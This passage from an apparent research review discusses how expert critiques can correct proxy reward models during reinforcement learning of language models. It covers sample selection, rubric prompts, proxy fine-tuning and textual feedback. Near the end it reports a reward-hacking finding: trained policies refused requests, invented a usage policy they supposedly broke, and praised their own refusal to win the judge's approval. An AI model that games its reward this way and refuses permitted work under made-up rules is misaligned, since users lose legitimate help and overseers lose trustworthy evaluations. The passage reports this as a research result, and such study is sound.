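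The simulated judge also makes its random choices by exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, while people may tire, follow different standards or contradict themselves in ways that the formula does not cover. The same judge both provides the labels and measures the result, as in Ye and Benton's story setting. With human judges, a run of 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would have to wait for their answers more than 300 times.

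Other researchers also can't easily check the result, because the paper describes the main features of the algorithms without enough detail to reproduce them. A developer can reasonably conclude that choosing pairs may save labels, but not that a budget can rely on a tenfold saving, let alone a thousandfold one.

### Other tests of selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that random selection was very hard to improve on. The experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with labels collected on the policy's current outputs.

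Their selection rule first takes the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, as measured by entropy. From those prompts, it then takes the pairs of responses with the largest difference in *implicit reward*, which DPO derives from how much more likely a response has become since the start of training. The policy already strongly favours one response in each of these pairs, so a label is most useful when the policy favours the wrong one.

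The rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a strong open reward model as the judge, win rates were around 50–60% with both methods. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the rule did worse than random selection. It also took about 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training. The extra time would matter little if each label took a specialist an hour and the rule reduced the number of labels needed.

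Selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks barely changed with selected pairs but fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, because runs occasionally collapsed. The difference was much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule may reduce variance in unstable settings but does not make labels more efficient. They tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

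An earlier study comes closer to Ye and Benton's arrangement because the expert's judgements train a proxy, which then does most of the labelling. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write four responses to each of up to 16,800 prompts. A GPT model acted as the expert and gave a small share of the responses a written justification and a score from 0 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Llama-2 on these gradings and used it to score the remaining responses. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for DPO.

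Chen and colleagues trained an evaluator on 1,500 expert gradings, with 200 more for validation, and used it to label more than nine times as many pairs. Training the policy on these roughly 15,000 pairs improved it by over one percentage point on AlpacaEval2, a test of instruction following, and on the five-example version of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training the policy directly on the same expert gradings improved it by less than 0.1 points. The gradings therefore improved the policy much more when they were used to train an evaluator, though both gains were small.

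Chen and colleagues also tried to select a varied set of examples. Their *coreset* method represents each example as a point and picks a subset so that every example in the pool is close to a selected one. The method has two versions, in which the point represents either the prompt and response together or the prompt alone. The table shows the change from the starting policy in percentage points.

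| Expert gradings | AlpacaEval2, random | Varied responses | Varied prompts | MMLU, random | Varied responses | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.70 | −0.83 | −0.04 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| 1,700 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| 4,800 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The varied sets did better than random ones in seven of eight comparisons on MMLU, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but worse in five of eight on AlpacaEval2. Results typically varied by about half a point between runs, so most of these differences could be chance. The AlpacaEval2 results got worse beyond about 1,200 gradings for random selection and 1,700 for the varied sets, even though the evaluator's accuracy kept rising. Here a better evaluator did not reliably produce a better policy, which makes it even harder to judge a selection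 rule only by its effect on the evaluator.

Selection looks most powerful in a simulation without any language model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave 100 items hidden values and simulated noisy comparisons between them. They then tested how closely several methods could estimate the values. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments and proceeds in rounds. After each round it pairs items whose next comparison looks most uncertain, according to the product

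$$IG(x_i,x_j) = P(x_i \succ x_j)\,P(x_j \succ x_i)$$

This is largest when both probabilities are 50%. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 to give better estimates with the usual statistical model, so the method used about 86% fewer comparisons.

This simulation differs from training a proxy because its 100 items stay the same. They form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average. In training, the policy keeps writing new outputs, and the proxy has to learn from past judgements how to score outputs that nobody has judged. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge that a reward model must also do this, and present their method as a way to assemble better data for it. Another problem is that when each item in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of winning, the judge may find them equally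 good, and further comparisons would then reveal little beyond the tie.

### Why the findings differ

One possible explanation is the number of examples the proxy can use. A prompt includes five to ten critiques, and the language model that processes them can already broadly recognize good writing, so critiques of any ten stories may be enough to convey the expert's main standards. A reward model like that of Asghari and colleagues trains on thousands of choices, so a slightly better choice at each step can add up. The gains in Chen and colleagues remained small and uncertain with up to 4,800 gradings, which suggests that more examples alone aren't enough. But Chen and colleagues selected for variety, and a rule based on uncertainty might have worked better.

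The benefit of selection may also depend on how much information the expert gives about each output. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and a choice between near copies gives almost no useful information. A full critique describes several strengths and weaknesses, so even a critique of an unremarkable story can correct the proxy, and selection would then add less. Ye and Benton showed that critiques matter by training robust proxies on full grading traces, but they did not test whether selection helps more without critiques.

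Random selection remained competitive when Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison with three versions of GPT-5 as the judge. This is partial evidence against the explanation that noisy or weak labels hid the advantage of selection, since better judges should then have revealed it. Oh and colleagues suggest instead that a capable model's current outputs are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well. This hypothesis fits poorly with the gains from selection that Asghari and colleagues found with equally fresh responses, unless the difference lies in the uncertainty model or in DPO's lack of a separate reward model.

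Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Researchers could do so by fine-tuning proxies on the same number of expert judgements, with critiques for half the proxies and only scores or choices for the rest. Within each half, they would compare random selection with selection by an ensemble. If ensemble selection helped only the proxies trained without critiques, the richness of the feedback would explain much of the conflict. If it helped both groups, the prompt's small capacity would be the likelier reason for Ye and Benton's null result.

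Until then, random selection is the better default for a developer who collects critiques, partly because the same random batch can both correct the proxy and show whether over-optimisation has begun. Its average score estimates the policy's current expert reward. A selected batch can't provide this estimate without a correction for how it was chosen. Max-variance selection, for example, tends to pick stories with low grades, so their average could suggest a decline that hasn't happened. A developer who wants to try active selection should therefore choose part of each batch at random, use that part for the check, and compare what the proxy learns from the random and selected parts.

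## Updating the proxy by changing its prompt

A language model that grades stories can apply new standards as soon as it receives new instructions. Updating the proxy this way involves no training and uses only a handful of critiques at a time. Ye and Benton put the expert's critiques directly into the proxy's prompt or had a language model condense them into a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each one.

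### From critiques to a new proxy

Each update starts with fresh outputs from the current policy, some for training prompts and some for validation prompts. The expert grades them, and the researchers store the grading traces together with those from earlier rounds and checks. They then proceed as follows:

1. They produce a candidate grading prompt from a few of the critiques of training outputs.
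2. The proxy grades the validation outputs with this prompt, and the researchers calculate the advantage correlation with the expert.
3. They repeat both steps for the other candidates and keep the three prompts with the highest correlation.
4. The three prompts together form the new proxy. It grades each of the policy's outputs several times, and the average is the reward.
5. The policy trains against this proxy until one of the regular checks shows a fall in expert reward, and then the next update begins.

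| Setting | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate prompts per update | 20 | 10 |
| Validation outputs | 800 (50 prompts, 16 outputs each) | 960 (60 prompts, 16 outputs each) |
| Prompts kept | 3 | 3 |
| Proxy grades per output in training | 6 | 3 |

The expert scores the validation outputs only once, however many candidates the researchers try, so testing extra candidates requires only proxy grades, about 16,000 per update for stories. If the candidates' correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best three of ten will average about 0.11 above the mean candidate, and the best three of 20 about 0.15. Going from 20 candidates to 40 would add only another 0.03.

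Averaging repeated grades also raises the correlation. Suppose the random variation in the proxy's grades for one story is as large as the variation in its average grades between stories. A single grade then reaches 71% of the correlation a noise-free proxy would have, the average of three grades reaches 87%, and the average of six reaches 93%.

### What the proxy's prompt contains

To produce a rubric, Ye and Benton give the expert model ten outputs, each with the expert's complete grading and the proxy's. They instruct it to find where the two gradings differ, especially because of systematic blind spots in the proxy. The expert model then lists criteria with weights that imitate the expert's priorities, and turns the list into a complete grading prompt. The prompt must explain exactly how to score each criterion and add up the scores, so a weak model can follow it easily. It must not mention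 that the aim is to match an expert.

The instructions emphasise what makes one story deserve a higher score than another. If a proxy scores every story too high, telling it to be stricter with all of them would leave the advantages unchanged, whereas a rule about weak endings could change the ranking. Ye and Benton also forbid general guidance about the range of scores. This could be a drawback, because nothing in the rubric then keeps good stories from all scoring close to 100.

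Ye and Benton compare this step to an expert writing a rubric by hand. With human experts, somebody would have to write 20 rubrics for each update, which is far more work than writing ten critiques. A language model could write the rubrics from the experts' critiques, but it might understand those critiques less well than Opus 4.1 understands its own.

Few-shot prompts omit the rubric and show the proxy five complete gradings by the expert. These examples appear either in a single message or as earlier turns of a conversation, as if the proxy had written the gradings itself.

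Both forms use the same grading prompt for every task. Ye and Benton also tried a separate prompt for each story topic or research proposal, using two, four or six expert gradings of outputs for that task. The gradings could again serve as examples or as material for a rubric. They did not search among candidates or check for over-optimisation in these runs.

### Results for stories and plans

| Proxy's prompt | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
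|---|---|---|
| Expert's original grading prompt (uncorrected proxy) | 8% | 39% |
| One rubric for all tasks | up to 35% | about 35% |
| One set of examples for all tasks | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| A rubric for each task | minimal gain | no improvement |
| Examples for each task | about 35% | no improvement |

For stories, the shared rubric used about 3,000 expert samples over four rounds, but almost all of the improvement from 8% to 35% came before the second update. A developer could therefore get most of the gain by writing a good rubric at the start, updating it at most once, and stopping when the expert reward falls.

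Few-shot prompts failed sooner than rubrics, although some had high correlations at first, and adding new examples after the first round hardly raised the correlation. One possible reason is that a rubric states a rule that applies to any story, while a proxy given only examples has to infer the rule and may pick up superficial features instead.

When each topic had its own prompt, the pattern reversed and examples worked better than rubrics. Two examples per topic recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 expert samples over four rounds. Expert reward levelled off after a couple of rounds. This was also the run in which the stories became extremely long at step 700. Examples may help more when they share the new story's topic, because the proxy can compare that story directly with one the expert has graded. A rubric based on two stories could easily turn their accidental features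 into rules.

The comparison between shared and separate rubrics gives the shared ones an advantage, because they were the best three of 20, while the researchers used each topic's rubric without testing alternatives. By the estimate above, this selection alone could add 0.15 to the shared rubrics' correlation.

For plans, three rounds with a shared rubric recovered slightly less than training on the uncorrected proxy, and rounds after the first again brought no substantial gain. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on grading. Haiku 4.5 did grade well enough with the expert's original prompt to produce large gains. But the two settings also differ in the task, the expert and the original grading prompt, so the model's ability may not be the reason. Researchers could test this without training a policy by having Haiku 4.5 grade the stories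 with and without the rubrics and comparing its grades with the expert's existing scores.

### Why later rubrics stopped helping

Ye and Benton think that a proxy's judgement becomes harder to change through its prompt as a policy trains against it. After 350 training steps on stories, they collected new critiques and produced new prompts, but the correlation generally stayed below its starting level. Fine-tuning the Qwen3-8B proxy on critiques did make it better at judging later outputs, so those outputs must have contained differences that a proxy could learn to recognise.

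The evidence from plans is less clear. With Haiku 4.5, further rounds of fine-tuning also often failed to raise the correlation, yet the fine-tuned proxies recovered the whole gap. So the correlation can stay low after fine-tuning as well as after a prompt change, and a low correlation doesn't always prevent progress.

The correlation can also fall even if the proxy's judgement has not got worse. Training tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so random variation accounts for more of the differences between the expert's scores. In the earlier example, this noise limited the correlation to 0.74. If the spread in the stories' true quality shrank from 5 points to 3, the limit would fall to 0.55. Having the expert grade some stories from late in training several times would show how much of the decline is due to this.

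Researchers could test this explanation without expert samples by giving the proxy an arbitrary instruction, such as deducting 20 points from any story that contains dialogue. They could then compare how well the proxy applies it to early and late stories. If prompts lose their influence, the deduction should be smaller or less consistent for late stories.

They could also give the late rubrics to a more capable model that isn't the expert, and compare its agreement with the expert when it has the rubrics and when it doesn't. If the rubrics helped this model but not the proxy, the rubrics would be sound but the proxy would be unable to apply them. If they helped neither, better rubrics would be the first thing to try.

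The policy itself may be another obstacle, because over-optimisation is hard to reverse. Ye and Benton trained fresh policies from the original model using fine-tuned proxies. Training fresh policies with the late rubrics as well would show whether these rubrics are poor or came too late to help a damaged policy.

### Rewriting the policy's instructions instead

The expert's critiques can also go to the policy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves a system's prompts without changing any model's weights. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats these steps:

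1. Choose a prompt from the pool, favouring those that do best on many individual validation tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it handles some tasks especially well.
2. Run the system with this prompt on a small batch of training tasks, and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Have a language model diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
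4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, the method returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. Agrawal and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on six tasks, including multi-step question answering, mathematics and instruction following. It outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using as few as one thirty-fifth as many outputs.

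With the expert's critiques as the written feedback, this baseline recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for plans. Ye and Benton conclude that the best performance requires changing the policy's weights.

The two sets of results are compatible. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, the system searches for documents in two stages, and the improved prompt tells the model to look for what the first search missed rather than rephrase the question. A model can follow such advice immediately, but Qwen3-8B may know that a story should avoid clichés and still be unable to write a fresh one. Agrawal and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO runs of 24,000 outputs, while the ceiling runs for stories and plans used about 100,000 and were probably harder to match.

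Noisy scores could also have interfered with step 4. If half of the variance in story quality comes from the topic, as assumed earlier for the stopping rule, the difference between two prompts on a batch of five stories has a standard error of about 5 points. The method would then reject many prompts that are two or three points better and accept many that are no better.

### Adding criteria at every training step

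Ye and Benton revise the rubric only after a check has shown a decline. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and extend it at every training step. The human-written rubrics average about ten criteria for general questions and 18 for science and mathematics.

For each prompt, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from either the original policy or the policy before the latest update. The language model o3-mini looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight. GPT-4.1-mini decides whether each response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the highest possible total.

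Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error in the policy's training signal. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. If g is the gradient for the true reward, ĝ the gradient for the rubric's reward, and w_I the weights of the missing criteria, then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

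where π is the probability that the policy gives to its response. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But the proof doesn't cover criteria that are wrong, and these would introduce new errors.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward. In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are percentage win rates after training on general questions. The last column gives average rubric scores after separate training on science and mathematics.

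| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 |
| One overall score from a language model | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 |

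Criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points over fixed human rubrics, but by only 2.4 points after adjusting for length. The gain from the fixed rubrics disappeared after the same adjustment, so much of the improvement on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers. The smaller gains on science and mathematics are better evidence that the additional criteria help, because the evaluation for those subjects uses only human-written criteria.

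This method doesn't reduce expert work in the way that Ye and Benton intend. People wrote more than 33,000 criteria for the science and mathematics training questions before training began. During training, o3-mini proposes the new criteria without consulting the people who wrote the originals.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also revises a separate rubric for each question at every step, but language models write all of the criteria. The policy is a model based on Qwen3-8B, trained to search for sources and write long research reports. The initial criteria draw on documents from a web search. New ones reward useful information that the policy has found, or penalise tricks such as copying text from sources to improve the citation score. After each step, the method discards criteria on which all responses score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

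Without the evolving criteria, average performance on the test benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. In a separate 500-step comparison of fixed rubrics, training raised the model's average from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general grading prompt for all questions, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on searches for each question.

In Ye and Benton's story setting, by contrast, a shared rubric worked and separate rubrics did not. This may be because a rubric for a research question can include facts that a good answer needs, which a general prompt can't supply. A story topic of a few words involves no such facts, so most of what makes one story better than another applies to all topics.

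Shao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B instead of the GPT models to write and apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained 4.4 points, versus 5.7 with the GPT models. A small model can therefore write and apply useful rubrics for a policy of its own size, at least when it can use search results and compare several answers.

### Rubrics for the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, refine their rubrics before training, and use responses from stronger models to do so. They reason that training makes good outputs more common, so a proxy's mistakes about the best outputs do the most damage. Suppose that the true quality of the original policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy's scores are too, though perhaps in a different order. Let q(s) be the true quality of an output with proxy score s, and let β be the strength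 of the KL penalty. Ideal training then brings the average true quality to a weighted average of q:

$$Q=\int_0^1 w(s)\,q(s)\,ds,\qquad w(s)\propto \exp(s/\beta)$$

where the weights w(s) integrate to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to outputs with high proxy scores. With β = 0.02, a perfect proxy raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.98. A proxy that ranks the worse half of the outputs in reverse order does just as well. If it reverses the better half instead, average quality only reaches 0.52.

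GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The method uses this rubric to score responses from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 then refines the rubric to distinguish between the two highest-scoring responses. The process repeats. For a medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers received equal scores until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging.

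Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. On medical questions, its win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics. Refining the rubrics with one pair of answers from a weaker model raised this to 22.4%, one pair from a stronger model to 26.5%, and four pairs from a varied set of strong models to 34.4%. Over-optimisation also began much later with the most refined rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

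The refinement improved the rubrics' accuracy mainly on pairs of high-quality responses, where the theory predicts that accuracy matters. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors, compared with a rise from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker responses.

This suggests another reason why Ye and Benton's rubrics stopped helping. They wrote the rubrics from the policy's own outputs, which may have included few excellent stories. It would be easy to add some stories by stronger models to the ten examples. The expert would have to grade those stories too, but only once, before training, because the researchers could reuse the gradings at every update.

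### Replacing criteria that no longer distinguish outputs

In Ye and Benton's later rounds, the proxy's scores were close to the maximum even after an update. Several methods address this saturation. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria during training with ones that capture the remaining differences in quality. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores the same, so the rewards stay on one scale. *EvoRubric* (2026) combines fixed base criteria with evolving ones and retires those that have become saturated. The fixed criteria should limit how far the standard can drift.

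Outputs can receive equal scores because the rubric fails to distinguish them or because they have become alike, and only the first is a reason to change the rubric. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) separates the two cases. It uses the first to improve the model that writes rubrics, and excludes the second from the policy's training. The same distinction would help to diagnose Ye and Benton's later rounds, since no rubric can usefully rank eight nearly identical stories.

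A criterion can also distinguish outputs without measuring quality. If half of a policy's stories begin with dialogue, a criterion that rewards opening with dialogue will give widely varying scores, and a method that selects for variation may keep it. *MetaRubric* (2026) accepts a revised criterion only if it passes a test on held-out cases. Researchers could base such a test on expert scores. A language model would propose new criteria during training, and the researchers would keep only those that raise the advantage correlation on outputs the expert has already graded. New criteria would then need no new expert samples until the policy's outputs had changed too much for the old scores to be a useful test.

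## Updating the proxy by further training

A new prompt can only draw on the proxy's existing ability to judge stories. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) changes the proxy's weights, so it can also train the proxy to detect differences that it missed before. In Ye and Benton's experiments, fine-tuning recovered far more of the gap than any change of prompt, but it usually required more expert samples.

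### Training on the expert's gradings

The procedure has a fixed timetable:

1. The untrained policy writes a first batch of outputs. The expert grades them, and the researchers fine-tune the proxy on the grading traces.
2. The policy trains against this proxy for a set number of steps.
3. The latest policy writes new outputs for all the training prompts, and the expert grades these too.
4. The researchers fine-tune the proxy on the new traces. The policy continues from its current weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

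In the main version, *full-trace distillation*, the proxy learns to reproduce the expert's whole grading word by word. If x is the prompt, y the output and z₁, z₂, … the tokens of the expert's trace, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t}\log p(z_t \mid x, y, z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the proxy gives to the next token. During reinforcement learning, the proxy then writes a critique of its own for every output and ends with a score, which becomes the reward.

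| Setting | Expert gradings in the first batch | New gradings per update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

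In the ultra-light setting, the first batch contains six stories for each of the 500 training prompts, and each update adds three more. The policy gained about 31 points of expert reward, compared with 14 for the best proxy prompt. For plans, both settings gained the full 18 points, compared with 7 for the uncorrected proxy.

The light and ultra-light settings differ less than the table suggests. The proxy went through each batch three times in the light setting and nine times in the ultra-light one, so it trained on 27,000 gradings in both, counting repeats. The threefold difference in expert samples made no visible difference to the result. The heavy setting used more samples, but it also trained the proxy on more gradings (60,000, counting repeats) and left more time between updates, so we can't attribute its advantage to the extra expert samples alone. Researchers could test whether the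 longer training matters by giving the proxy in the light setting the same amount.

Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall in the two lighter settings mainly to reinforcement learning becoming unstable in later rounds. They used the same reinforcement learning hyperparameters in all experiments for a fair comparison, and think tuning them might prevent the instability. If so, 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 per update could be enough for more than 80%. Chance may also explain part of the difference between 80% and 100%, since each method was run only once or twice.

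For plans, further rounds of fine-tuning often did not raise the proxy's agreement with the expert, so most of the benefit may have come from the first batch of gradings. A run that never updated the proxy after the first 3,000 gradings would show whether the later gradings were necessary.

### Why a small first batch does harm

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of gradings made its scores agree less well with the expert's. With more gradings and several passes through them, the advantage correlation rose well above its starting level. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a first batch of about 1,000 to 10,000 gradings.

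One likely reason for the dip is that very few of the training tokens belong to the score. If a trace has 800 tokens and the score takes up two, that is 0.25% of what the proxy learns to predict. Imitating the expert's vocabulary and layout reduces the loss fastest, so the proxy may write critiques that sound like Opus 4.1 before it can tell which stories deserve them.

Training the proxy to copy the expert's traces may also replace a way of reaching judgements that it was already good at with one that it needs many examples to learn. Ye and Benton ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, while Opus 4.1 graded stories without extended thinking. If this explanation is right, the dip should be smaller when the training text resembles what the proxy normally writes.

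A developer can check for the dip by holding out part of the first batch, with several outputs per prompt, and comparing the proxy's advantage correlation on it before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowers the correlation, the policy can train on the original proxy's scores for the first hundred steps or so while the expert grades more outputs.

### Critiques without scores

*Context distillation* teaches the proxy with gradings in its own words. For each output in the batch:

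1. The proxy receives the output together with the expert's critique and writes a grading of its own, ending with a score. It can do this several times to produce different versions.
2. The researchers discard any grading that mentions the additional information.
3. They fine-tune the proxy to write the remaining gradings when it sees only the output.

Suppose the expert objects that a story about a shipwreck ends with a rescue boat arriving by chance. The proxy, given this critique, might write that the ending is unearned and give the story a score of 58. After training on many such gradings, it should identify unearned endings without an expert's critique. The second step removes sentences with phrases such as "as the reviewer points out", because they would teach the proxy to refer to a reviewer even when there isn't one.

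Ye and Benton tried two versions of this in the story setting. In one, the proxy was given the expert's critique, reasoning about the score, and score. In the other, it was given only the critique and had to choose the score itself. Both recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as full-trace distillation with the same expert samples. The amount of training was also similar, since up to three versions of each of the 3,000 gradings, over three passes, again gives up to 27,000 training examples.

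The proxy didn't have to match the expert's scores. GRPO uses only advantages, so the proxy could be more lenient than the expert without affecting training.

The result would help human experts most. An editor can say what is wrong with a story more easily than they can decide whether it deserves 61 or 63, and two editors may agree on its faults but use the scale very differently. But Opus 4.1 was prompted to base a score on its critiques, so it probably assessed the whole story more explicitly in them than an editor would in margin notes. The developer also still needs some expert scores or comparisons to tell whether the policy is improving.

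### Scores without critiques

For the opposite test, Ye and Benton discarded the critiques and trained the proxy on the scores alone. They added a small output layer that turns the model's final internal state into a number, so this proxy writes nothing before it scores a story. They trained it with the Huber loss, which for an error e (the predicted score minus the expert's) is

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

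where δ is a chosen threshold. Large errors count in proportion to their size instead of its square, so a few odd scores can't dominate the training.

This proxy received as much data as the one in the heavy setting, with 20,000 scores at the start and 10,000 at each update, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. The ultra-light proxy started with less than a sixth as many expert judgements, yet the policy trained against it closed 80% of the gap with 500 steps between updates.

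A single score carries roughly 1.3 bits of information about a story's quality, if the quality of the stories has a standard deviation of about 10 points, Opus 4.1's random error has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and both are normally distributed. The score also doesn't show which feature of the story the expert disliked. If stories with long sentences happened to score badly in the first batch, a proxy trained only on scores could learn to penalize long sentences, whereas a critique would have identified the real fault.

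### The expert's text or the proxy's reasoning

The proxy trained on traces also writes a critique before it scores each output, which the score-only proxy does not do. Ye and Benton's comparison therefore can't show whether the trace-trained proxy's robustness comes from the expert's text, from the reasoning it writes when grading, or from both.

A larger experiment varies them more systematically. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b as the expert. It gave about 164,000 outputs a score from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes on these gradings. Some of these proxies learned to state the score immediately. Others learned to reproduce the expert's reasoning first, and then trained further by reinforcement learning with the reward

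$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the expert's score and ŝ the proxy's. The proxies that scored immediately were still language models predicting the score as text, so the type of output layer can't explain the difference between the two groups.

After fine-tuning, the immediate scorers and the reasoning proxies agreed about equally well with the expert on a fixed test set. But policies trained against the immediate scorers over-optimised, while those trained against the reasoning proxies reached very high expert reward. A reasoning proxy with 4 billion parameters did better than an immediate scorer with 14 billion, so the extra size did not make up for the lack of reasoning.

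Liu and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Some proxies reasoned before scoring but learned only from the reward above, without seeing the expert's reasoning. These were much less effective, so reasoning before scoring isn't enough by itself. The immediate scorers still failed to produce strong policies when given rubrics written by the expert. Longer reasoning at grading time led to better policies. The table combines these findings with Ye and Benton's.

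| | Learned from the expert's text | Learned from scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Writes before scoring | High expert reward in both studies | Less effective (Liu and colleagues) |
| Scores immediately | Rubrics in the prompt were not enough (Liu and colleagues) | Over-optimisation in both studies |

Both the expert's text and the reasoning seem to matter, but the lower left cell is only partly filled, because reading a rubric isn't the same as training on thousands of critiques. Researchers could fill it using gradings they already have. They would put the score before the critique in each trace, fine-tune the proxy on these traces, and stop it at grading time once it had written the score. The proxy would then have learned from the expert's text but couldn't reason in writing before scoring.

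In Liu and colleagues' study, however, the policies earned their high expert rewards through a trick that worked on the expert itself. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and added an assessment praising the refusal. With this trick, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

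A proxy that imitates the expert closely may therefore pass on the expert's weaknesses, and neither expert reward nor PGR can reveal them. Anyone reading a few outputs would notice a trick this crude, but might miss a subtler one. Liu and colleagues' proxies were also trained on far more gradings than a scarce expert could provide, so their findings may not hold for proxies trained on only a few thousand.

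### Written feedback for the policy

Several studies use critiques to train a model that writes or revises answers, without a separate reward proxy. In one of the earlier studies, *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct on at most 1,000 human critiques and revisions of chatbot answers. The model learned to criticise and revise answers by other chatbots. Its revisions of ChatGPT's answers won 56.6% of comparisons with the originals, and 65.9% after five rounds of revision. So a thousand written judgements can teach a model a useful skill, though these figures don't show that scores from the same people would have taught it less.

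Textual feedback doesn't always help. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy to write summaries that fit a given piece of feedback. During training, each summary came with the feedback it had received. Afterwards, the researchers put the best feedback, such as "Excellent", in front of each request.

The policy won 50% of comparisons against a policy trained with PPO when the summaries were labelled with one of five words, from "Horrible" to "Excellent". It won 36% when newly invented symbols replaced the words. The symbols also sorted the summaries into five levels, so the words probably helped because the model had already learned their meanings. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form critiques instead, the policy won 33%, and a reward model scored it slightly lower than the starting model. One possible reason is that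 "Excellent" is an easy target to set for the policy, but nobody knows in advance what the ideal critique of an unwritten summary would say.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that the one-word labels matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples, counting each prompt as one sample. But the policy wrote 96 summaries for each of the 19,000 prompts, and a reward model gave about 1.8 million scores to rank them and assign the labels. The method would therefore not help a developer who has few judgements.

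*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) also trains a policy to generate outputs that fit a given critique. In later rounds, the policy generates outputs with positive feedback as its target, and each output then receives new feedback, so the policy can learn even from outputs that don't receive positive feedback.

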